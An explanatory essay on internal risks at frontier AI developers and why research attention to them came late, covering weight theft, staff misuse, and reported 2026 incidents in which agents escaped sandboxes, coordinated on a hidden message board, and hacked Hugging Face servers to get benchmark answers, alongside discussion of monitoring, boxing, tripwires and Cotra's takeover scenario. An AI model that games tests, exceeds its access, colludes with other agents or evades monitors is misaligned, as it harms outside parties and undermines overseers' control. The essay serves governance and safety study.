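# What the late attention to AI developers' internal risks teaches about choosing research priorities

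## What are internal risks at an AI developer?

Internal risks are dangers that arise inside a company that builds AI models, either from models it has not released or from people with privileged access to them. They matter most at the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. For several years, most work on AI risk dealt with models after their public release. Sustained research on the period before release began only around 2024.

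### From training to release

A frontier model begins with a training run. Engineers use a program to feed a network a huge amount of text and other data and adjust the network's numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and, usually, refuse requests that could cause harm. The finished weights are computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, even without the company's permission.

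OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

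The middle stage can last for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023 (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*). Release doesn't always follow. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short of the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

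Several authors define internal deployment in nearly the same words. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making an AI system available for access and use exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and external deployment as making a system available to customers or the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" because the usual definition leaves out models that customers can also buy, though a company's engineers may do their most sensitive work with one. They prefer to include any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure.

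They have a point, since a model keeps its internal permissions when it goes on sale. The usual definition is also useful, because it picks out the systems that nobody outside the developer has had a chance to try.

### Three routes to harm without release

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, in which setting, and by what steps. Most early safety policies were based on a threat model in which a malicious customer causes the harm. Developers therefore did pre-deployment testing, which meant checking shortly before a model's public release whether a customer could use it to write malware or make a weapon, and adding safeguards if so.

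METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, is the clearest early statement of what safety efforts miss when they focus on the period just before release. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it counted its own past work among those efforts. The essay explains that this focus suits cars, toys and medical devices because those products mainly endanger their users. But a powerful model can endanger the public before release, merely because the company possesses or uses it. METR set out three ways this could happen.

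In **model theft**, someone copies the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm. The thief may be an outsider or an insider, meaning someone with authorised access. Testing a model's behaviour doesn't make its files harder to copy. METR says in a footnote that this danger is the hardest to undo. A company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing a public model or telling staff to stop using an internal one, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

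For example, in February 2025 a US grand jury charged a Google software engineer with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. Prosecutors alleged that between about May 2022 and May 2023 the engineer uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while secretly affiliated with two technology companies based in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. METR's category covers secrets like these as well as the models themselves.

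**Misuse by staff.** Employees might use a powerful model for their own ideological or practical ends, and a handful of people might secretly decide how to use it. Testing that starts only after internal use has begun comes too late to prevent this. Stix and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which a rogue employee tampers with the training of the next model so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee.

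The available example is much more modest. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations, after colleagues found a recording device in an executive conference room (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*). A court filing alleges that the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). These are accusations, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights. The tool seems to have done little more than a good search engine would. Still, the alleged misuse required only a staff account and the company's own documents, and testing how a model treats the public would not have addressed it.

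**A model might pursue goals nobody intended.** AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, now do much of the internal work. METR warned that such an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human helpers, possibly while still in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild real case, in which an unreleased model in internal use got round its sandbox to publish results that it had been instructed to post only on the company's messaging system. The existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of failure. The benchmark the model was working on did ask for public posting, so the episode looks more like misplaced persistence than a plot. This fits the view in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*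 that misbehaviour is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to carry out its orders than from one bent on destruction.

Real incidents can involve more than one route. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few members of a private chat group were using it within a day. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. Outsiders used the model without authorisation, with an insider's help and without stealing its weights.

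METR called pre-deployment testing necessary but insufficient. It also asked developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, secure model weights before building more powerful models, monitor internal activity, and tell the public how they manage models the public cannot see. In early 2025, the case for these measures rested mostly on reasoning and on comparisons with pathogen research and nuclear technology. By August 2026, a leading developer had conceded the premise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

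### How internal use differs from external use

The same underlying model can pose different risks inside the company than outside it. Here is a condensed version of Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| | External use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer restrictions, and sometimes models that comply with any request |
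| Permissions | Metered and logged access through a fixed interface | Access to company code, power to start training runs, freedom to change the model's instructions and tools |
| Tasks | Serving customers at arm's length | AI research, business strategy, analysis of detailed user data |
| Visibility | User reports, outside research, press coverage, scrutiny by competitors | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |

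Models that comply with any request are called helpful-only models. They lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. METR gives the example of an image generator that will produce a photorealistic picture of any scene, with no filter or watermark. Developers have a sound reason to keep such models, because testers cannot measure how much a model could help a criminal if it refuses to answer. Developers also have less respectable reasons to neglect safeguards. Stix and colleagues observe that safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company's reputation benefits less from the safety of a product that customers never see.

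Evidence about internal models' permissions has improved since April 2025, when Stix and colleagues had to call their own account speculative because nothing public showed what these models could reach. OpenAI has since disclosed some of this information. Its November 2026 policy lets staff give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can also call on other models and change the code they depend on, so a check at any single point, such as a filter on what users type, catches only part of what the whole system can do.

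Outsiders can also see more of developers' internal AI use than before, though the improvement is smaller than it may appear. Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026 that internal use sends no signals to the outside. Within weeks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Later that year, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models and systems, some of them unreleased, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Both arrangements depend on the agreement of the company being examined, whereas any customer can test a released model and publish the results.

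Internal use also has safety advantages. The users are employees whom the company can identify, there are far fewer of them than customers, and the company can cut off their access immediately. OpenAI says that limited, monitored internal use exposed the failures of its long-running model in time to fix them before wider access. This is a good argument for having an internal stage, but only if the company actually monitors use, and until recently nobody outside could check whether it did.

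### Why internal use comes upstream of release

Kwon and Casper argue that internal models matter even to someone who cares only about the models the public can use, because internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment. Developers use their current models to build the next ones, so choices made inside the company today affect what reaches the public later, and how soon.

Much of that building is already automated. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that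 can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An internal model might have a flaw nobody has noticed while it writes some of the code that trains its successor, produces some of the successor's training examples, and helps run the tests the successor must pass. Charnock and colleagues say that a misaligned or compromised model in that position could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable weaknesses into code, or poison the successor's training data. The successor might then be released to the public with the same flaw and a good test result that the flawed model had helped produce. An insider could also deliberately introduce a flaw by the same route. Either problem would be hard to find by examining only the released model.

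Hours of agent time measure activity, and OpenAI cautions that its research as a whole probably will not speed up as fast as its use of agents grows. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. In the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention is a chance to catch a fault, and interventions will become rarer if OpenAI succeeds in its plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

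Automation also gives developers a motive to keep their best models internal. Stix and colleagues predicted that a company able to multiply its research staff with AI might earn more from using its strongest model than from selling access to it, and might release less as a result. This is still a forecast, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra isn't evidence of such a motive, because the company gave safety as its reason. If the forecast proves right, a larger share of the most capable systems will never be released to the public.

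Researchers could have done most of this reasoning earlier than they did, because very little of it needed confidential information. A company always has a model before releasing it, employees have always been able to steal from their employers, and developers had said openly that they wanted AI to help build AI.

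## How late was the attention, and by what standard?

A few people published this reasoning earlier, so the delay can be measured. The attention came anywhere from eleven years late to about a year early, depending on when the count starts.

### From a boxed machine to a company workforce

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a research group that tests an AI in a sandbox. The system behaves well, and behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out and disaster follows. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. A weak system whose aims differ from its makers' has good reason to cooperate, but it loses that reason once it is strong enough to get its way. The story is only a partial precedent for the later worry about internal use, because the researchers are falsely reassured inside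 the laboratory but the harm happens outside, after they release the system.

Another chapter of the book comes closer. John Danaher's 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies covers "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few narrow channels, in the extreme case only by typing yes or no. Bostrom doubted that anyone could isolate a system perfectly while people still talked to it. He also discussed tripwires, detectors that would shut a project down if the AI tried to break out or showed unexpected abilities. He thought they were useful during development but warned that developers might grow impatient with alarms that kept interrupting their work. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an older paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, examines how dangerous an AI would be if it only answered questions, and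 whether boxing would help.

In these works the boxed AI is an object of study, and nobody in the building uses it for everyday work. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) added a scenario of such internal use. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex, then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including research on chips and on AI itself. Their discoveries pay for more copies and make each copy more capable. Magma's staff soon cannot follow what is happening in their data centre, and they rely on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argued that Alex's training would have rewarded it for looking obedient rather than for being obedient, and that the copies would eventually find it worthwhile to take control.

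Cotra calls the stage when copies of Alex start work "deployment", but this stage doesn't require Magma to sell Alex to anyone. That makes the scenario the clearest early account of what people now call internal deployment. It still treats the training period before that stage as fairly safe, because Alex has no free access to the internet and Magma's engineers can easily switch it off. Cotra flagged this as a simplification and expected real companies to have no clear line between training a model and using it.

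Ngo's *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (2024) described threat models under the name "internal deployment", and Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) called unauthorised use of a model inside its developer "an underrated possibility". It is unclear which came first, because Shlegeris's post was public by 3 June, while Ngo's thread was posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 July, a few months after it first appeared on Twitter.

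Organisations took up the subject in 2025. In January, METR published its essay on danger before release. In February, METR (2025) repeated the point in its report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, giving it as one reason its tests could not rule out large-scale risks from the model. On 16 April, Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the report by Stix and colleagues. They judged that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" and said they wanted to start a conversation about it.

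Apollo Research reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. It found that regulators could read the word "deploy" in most of them broadly enough to include internal use, though few were clearly written with internal use in mind. It then proposed a framework under which developers would test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, before staff began to use it. Developers would also restrict which employees could use the strongest systems, set up two internal bodies to oversee that use, share key facts with government agencies and plan jointly for emergencies. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which, among other things, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The signing came about fifteen months after Shlegeris's post.

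### The people with access

One would expect researchers to have noticed the danger from human insiders before the danger from models. Bostrom did notice it, and Danaher's summary for IEET explains that his book separates two problems of control. A project's backers must get their engineers to serve the backers' interests, and the engineers must get the AI to serve the engineers' interests. Bostrom considered the first problem a standard one, familiar from any business where owners hire managers, and concentrated on the second.

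Theft, the more familiar problem, came first. US prosecutors allege that a theft at Google began in about May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. RAND, an American research institute, published its work on securing model weights in 2024, about two years after the alleged theft began and a year before Apollo's report on internal deployment. So theft received systematic study a little sooner than rogue models did. Companies already had security departments, and protecting a valuable file required no new theory.

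Misuse by people who steal nothing is different, because writers who worried about people did not address it earlier than those who worried about AI systems. Forethought, a research group, published its report on AI-enabled coups in 2025, the same year as Apollo's report. Half of the Apollo report's account of the dangers also concerns misuse of this kind, in which a company gathers enough power unseen to disrupt democratic government.

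In a small example from 2025, xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Grok talks to the public, so anyone could see the effect on its answers. If an employee made the same kind of change to a model that only colleagues used, only those colleagues could notice.

### What OpenAI's models did in 2026

On 20 and 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models under internal use or testing had acted on the outside world against the company's wishes. The first announcement concerned the unreleased model that published its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, against instructions. The model took an hour to get round its restrictions, and OpenAI says that previous models had given up. The company quickly closed the submission, but other entrants in the public contest had already seen the method and went on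 to set records with it. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have lost anything, but the company could not take the information back.

OpenAI paused the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. According to Transformer, it appears to have told the public at least ten weeks after the event. In the meantime, it celebrated the same model's work in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

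The other case was much more serious. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with some of the usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never planned to release, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation.

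The agents wanted the answers to the exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of those the agents discussed on the board came from that group. After failing to solve them, the agents looked for solutions on other organisations' computers. On 11 July they began running their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part, and wrote that what they saw on the board was clearly wrong. The rest gained nothing, because much of their effort went into satisfying a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

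The incident also affected organisations other than Hugging Face, including a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had counted four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face that the models had used during the incident. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says none of its customer data was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. However, the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists, and it notified law enforcement.

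Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion itself and was the first to announce it, on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed odd activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day, so it acted quickly once it understood what had happened.

OpenAI took much longer to understand the problem than to notice it. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, and testing resumed once the team had made repairs. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about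 the message board or grasp its significance. Agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. The breach of Hugging Face came more than six weeks after that, and OpenAI's public admission came eight weeks after the first access.

OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published their own findings the same day. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). One of them was Cotra, who had published the Magma scenario four years earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only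 at events from 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fall outside those dates, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI, which had missed them.

### Late compared with what?

April 2025 is a reasonable date for the start of sustained attention, since Apollo found so little earlier work to build on. That is late if we count from the first statement of the idea, in Bostrom's book about eleven years earlier. But that standard is harsh, because somebody has suggested almost every danger early, and a field that pursued each suggestion at once would finish nothing. Cotra's scenario, published about three years before the Apollo work, is a fairer starting point. In it, a company uses copies of its own model to do its research, which is what distinguishes the modern problem from boxing. Three years would be a normal delay in most fields, but in AI it was long enough for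 Google to start generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, according to a 2024 figure cited by Stix and colleagues.

The date of the **first model capable enough for the idea to matter** is harder to determine, and it differs for each route to harm. Theft requires only a model or secrets worth stealing, and by the prosecutors' account Google had such secrets in 2022. For an agent that breaks out of a test, the evidence points to May 2026. The GitHub episode had happened by about the middle of that month, and the agents later involved at Hugging Face first reached the internet on 26 May. Apollo's report preceded both by about a year. May 2026 is the latest possible date, however, because the evidence comes from what one company chose to publish, and an earlier breakout could have gone unnoticed or unreported.

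The July breach may not have been the **first harm to outsiders**. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Any of those cases could have come earlier. The breach is a usable marker because it is the best-documented case. The table gives the time between each piece of early attention and the events of 2026.

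| Early attention | Before the first known breakouts (May 2026) | Before the Hugging Face breach (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | about 12 years | about 12 years |
| Cotra's scenario, 2022 | about 4 years | about 4 years |
| Shlegeris's post, June 2024 | 23 months | 25 months |
| METR's essay, January 2025 | 16 months | 18 months |
| Apollo's report, April 2025 | 13 months | 15 months |
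| SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 8 months | 10 months |

Every item in the table was early by the standard of harm from a rogue model. But RAND's work was late by the standard of theft, since it came about two years after the alleged copying at Google began.

Attention that comes before the harm is still too late if it leaves less time than defences take to build. Apollo's report left thirteen months before breakouts, and whether that was enough depends on how long it takes to build defences against them.

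Monitoring should have been feasible earlier. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on LessWrong, sets out a minimum that requires no scientific breakthrough: log all internal use of the strongest models, search the logs for signs of misbehaviour, and follow up on what turns up. OpenAI had already gone further in places. Before the incident, its automated monitors read models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the hacking evaluations. By 26 August, five weeks after it traced the breach to its own agents, OpenAI required these monitors for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

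OpenAI adds that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This supports the view that the company had the defence and merely failed to apply it, but less than it seems to, because the claim is about the system OpenAI was running in late August, after it had studied the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach. According to Axios, responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call still saw no need to stop the evaluation. Bostrom had worried that developers would tire of tripwires, and here the test continued after one went off. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run, which it could have done in 2025 with almost no effort or expense.

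Thirteen months looks short for building other defences. At the end of August OpenAI was still rebuilding the isolation around its research systems, with its largest planned training run on hold, and it described the effort as slow and expensive. It was also only beginning to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Nobody yet knows how long it will take for that training to work reliably. The attention probably came too late for these defences, even though it came before the harm.

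### Was it timely after all, or a rediscovery?

A defender of the field can reply that there was little to study before 2024. Cotra wrote in 2022 that models at the time lacked the creativity and self-awareness to behave like Alex, and expected experiments on them to reveal little. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and co-wrote its 2025 report, said after the July breach that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. "No longer" implies that it once was. Work done too early can also address the wrong problem. Part of the discussion of boxing in 2014 concerned whether an AI might send radio signals by moving electrons around in its processor, and whether a metal cage would stop it, but the agents of 2026 didn't need such exotic methods.

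This reply is right that detailed study of misbehaving agents would have had poor material to work with in 2022. But it does not cover theft or misuse by staff, which never depended on how well a model could act alone. Nor does it justify waiting for the capability to appear. OpenAI went from models that gave up to a model that needed an hour in the step from one system to its successors. Cotra had warned that indisputable evidence that models were able and inclined to seize power might come only months before an attempt. Much of what was missing in July, such as a rule for stopping a test, could have been designed without a capable model.

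Shlegeris said in 2024 that the ideas in the post were not very original, and boxing and tripwires had been in print for ten years, so others would say that the field merely rediscovered an old concern. But the older writers mostly had in mind a superintelligence that could outwit anyone guarding it, and the AI Bostrom typically describes hides its aims until it can win. The agents at OpenAI were far less capable. They cheated on a test and left written notes about it that investigators could later read. Someone who had taken Bostrom's 2014 account literally might have relaxed on seeing a model that was neither superintelligent nor secretive.

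The older writing also has little to offer on the arrangements that now make internal use risky: staff who give a model their own permissions, safeguards that a company applies to its customers' use but not to its own tests, and laws that depend on what "deploy" means. Researchers had to work those out in 2024 and 2025, but they could have taken from the older writing the assumption that a model may do harm while its makers are still testing it. Safety researchers had held that assumption for years before there were any products to test, but the companies' pre-deployment testing left it out.

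## Why did attention go to public release first?

The risk that a model could do harm before release was already known when the first rules for frontier AI were written. Documents from 2023 mention it, but they tie most of their detailed duties to release. Ignorance therefore explains little of the delay. Five other explanations fit the record better, though none fits all of it, and they call for different remedies.

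### What the first rules asked for

Two papers from 2023 did much to shape later policy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described how tests for dangerous abilities should inform decisions about training and release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered what governments should require by law. Both were non-binding proposals, but two companies soon made their own commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect in September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December.

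| | Before and during training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Test weaker models and forecast the new one's abilities; test at intervals during the run; delay or pause if results are worrying | Testing "could" be necessary | Risk assessment, time for outside testers, safeguards to match the results |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Tests during and just after training; risk assessment before training as a future standard | No separate duty, but perhaps a licence for development | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, release rules that depend on the risk, perhaps a licence |
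| Anthropic | Security ready before training a model at a new danger level; tests after every fourfold rise in effective computing power and every three months | From level 3, the same measures as for customers, plus monitored logs of staff use | From level 3, experts must try and fail to get serious help with catastrophic misuse |
| OpenAI | No further development of a model that scores "critical" after safeguards | No score required for staff use; tighter security if the model scores "high" or "critical" before safeguards | A score of "medium" or lower after safeguards |

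Shevlane and colleagues wrote only one sentence about internal use, at the end of their section on deployment. They suggested there that a coding assistant for AI researchers might need testing before internal use, in case it could insert subtle weaknesses into code. Elsewhere they told developers to guard against staff, contractors and the model itself, so they had thought of these dangers.

Anderljung and colleagues came closer to the later argument, giving several reasons why a licence for release might not be enough. Someone could steal the model before its release. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it widely, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never sell the model and instead use it to develop intellectual property. These reasons make up much of the case METR made in 2025. Yet the paper's minimum standards cover risk assessment,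 outside scrutiny, the decision to release and monitoring after release. Risk assessment before training appears only in a further list of practices that the group thought needed more development.

Experts at the time supported assessing risks before training almost as widely as before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

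Anthropic's policy treated internal use most seriously. It covered misuse by staff, theft, and a model escaping while employees were using it. But the special controls on staff use began at level 3 of the company's danger scale, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which leaves out use by employees. OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" to customers, but could keep developing it. One way for a model to score "high" was to carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks on a company's working code. The framework would therefore have kept the public from using the sort of model most useful to OpenAI's own researchers, while setting no required score for the researchers' use of it.

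### Rules borrowed from product safety

Regulators in many industries test a product before its sale, and the first writers on AI rules took the same approach. Shevlane and colleagues cited food, drugs, airliners and cars as examples. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release an AI model with the rules for medicines, which a firm can sell only after proper testing.

Such rules assume that a product endangers few outsiders before it is sold. Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary car company that lets employees race souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where they may hurt themselves but nobody outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an AI model is more like a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and lands on people on the ground.

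Governments seem to have made the same assumption. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* observes that the first wave of AI policy focused on the period just before deployment. Its examples are the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and the strategy of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

This explanation is incomplete, because better comparisons were already available. Anthropic based its scale on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous organisms, which a laboratory must meet even if it never intends to release anything. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that an experimental aircraft needs special certification before it flies, and that US laboratories must register to possess certain pathogens. The analogy with products can explain why people chose a release check by default, but not why they kept it as the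 main check after writing down the alternatives.

If borrowed rules were the main cause, the remedy would be to change when legal duties begin. A duty could begin when a company plans a large training run, or when its staff first use a model, instead of when the company offers the model for sale.

### Release was where outsiders had leverage

A company about to release a model wants customers, good publicity and permission to operate in large markets, which gives other people some influence over it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a regulator could deny a persistent offender access to the market. They also considered the possibility that companies would move to countries with laxer rules. One answer was to regulate the models that people in a given country can use, since people rarely move abroad to get a different model and companies want their business. This works only for models offered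 to the public. A company could train a model elsewhere and use it internally without needing that market.

Independent evaluators had even less power, but an upcoming release gave them a chance to ask for access. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals, which became METR, tested whether the models could spread by themselves, as Shevlane and colleagues reported. Each company then had a reason to publish something about the results, and users could check parts of what it published.

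This explains the evaluators' behaviour better than the governments'. An evaluator has to wait for an invitation, but a legislature can attach a duty to any stage of development. The period before training would have been convenient, because the most advanced training runs need enormous computing power and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold, partly because a regulator could apply it before the model existed.

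Regulators also have less leverage at release than they appear to. By then the company has already paid for the model. Blocking its sale removes one source of income, but the company can still use the model internally unless the law covers use as well.

The remedy here is again legal, but a wider definition of "deploy" would not be enough. Somebody would need the power to stop a training run or an internal deployment. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023, writing that a risky training run could eventually require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

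### Users produce evidence and secrets do not

Once a model is public, people discover things about it that its developer did not know. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that a company has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of its abilities. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, users found that it malfunctioned when given the string "solidgoldmagikarp". The Centre for Future Generations notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and that people bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch.

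Researchers and journalists could examine released models but had almost no information about internal use. In June 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that outsiders can check a company's claims about a released model, but that companies never share the checks they do before training, which could be completely slapdash. Barnes agreed, and said she knew of no public document showing that companies had controls to stop a malicious employee from stealing or misusing a model.

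This probably explains much of where experimental work went, and it may be a case of the streetlight effect, in which people search where evidence is easy to get. It explains the choice of threat models less well. A lack of incidents makes a danger hard to measure, but people can still think of it, and Cotra and METR had described this one mostly by reasoning.

To the extent that missing evidence was the cause, more information would help. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested two ways to provide it. Developers could report worrying test results to one another, to outside bodies or to regulators through an agreed procedure. They could also let outsiders critique their risk assessments before deployment. But this second proposal was tied to deployment, so it would have revealed little about a model that a company kept to itself.

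### Researchers needed the companies' permission

An outside group can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues expected outsiders to get access mainly through an API, the interface customers use to build software on a model. They expected the company's own staff to always have deeper access and understand the design better. A researcher working through the API sees roughly what a customer sees, and can easily start asking the same questions.

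Depending on companies for access might also make evaluators more polite. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that it was important not to punish companies for being open, and hesitated to single out OpenAI when others had published less. That is a good principle, but evaluators who need companies to invite them back would also find it easy to adopt.

Even where outside evaluators have gained more access, the terms remain restrictive. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI admitted four groups in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months, studying training and internal use, among other subjects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish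 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

But METR and Apollo, which both relied on companies for access, did the most to draw attention to internal use in 2025. Academics and government officials who didn't depend on developers were slower. Dependence limited what anyone could find out about internal models, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the most dependent groups from raising the subject.

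Independent funding, the usual remedy for dependence, would let an evaluator publish an unwelcome report without risking its income. The evaluator would also need a right of access to the company, which funding alone doesn't provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses dependence by ruling out reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and advising against any team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of the trust that helps to oversee the company.

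### Public misuse was the nearer danger

A few hundred employees can do little damage with a weak model, but releasing it to the public can still help many people write scams or propaganda. For a time, it was therefore reasonable to worry about customers first. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing models did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety, and Anthropic wrote that merely possessing the models of the day posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

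The weakness of models is the most persuasive of the five explanations for the years up to 2023, and the only one that partly justifies focusing on public release first. However, it doesn't cover theft, and it holds only while models remain weak. Researchers who set internal use aside for this reason need a way to notice when that changes.

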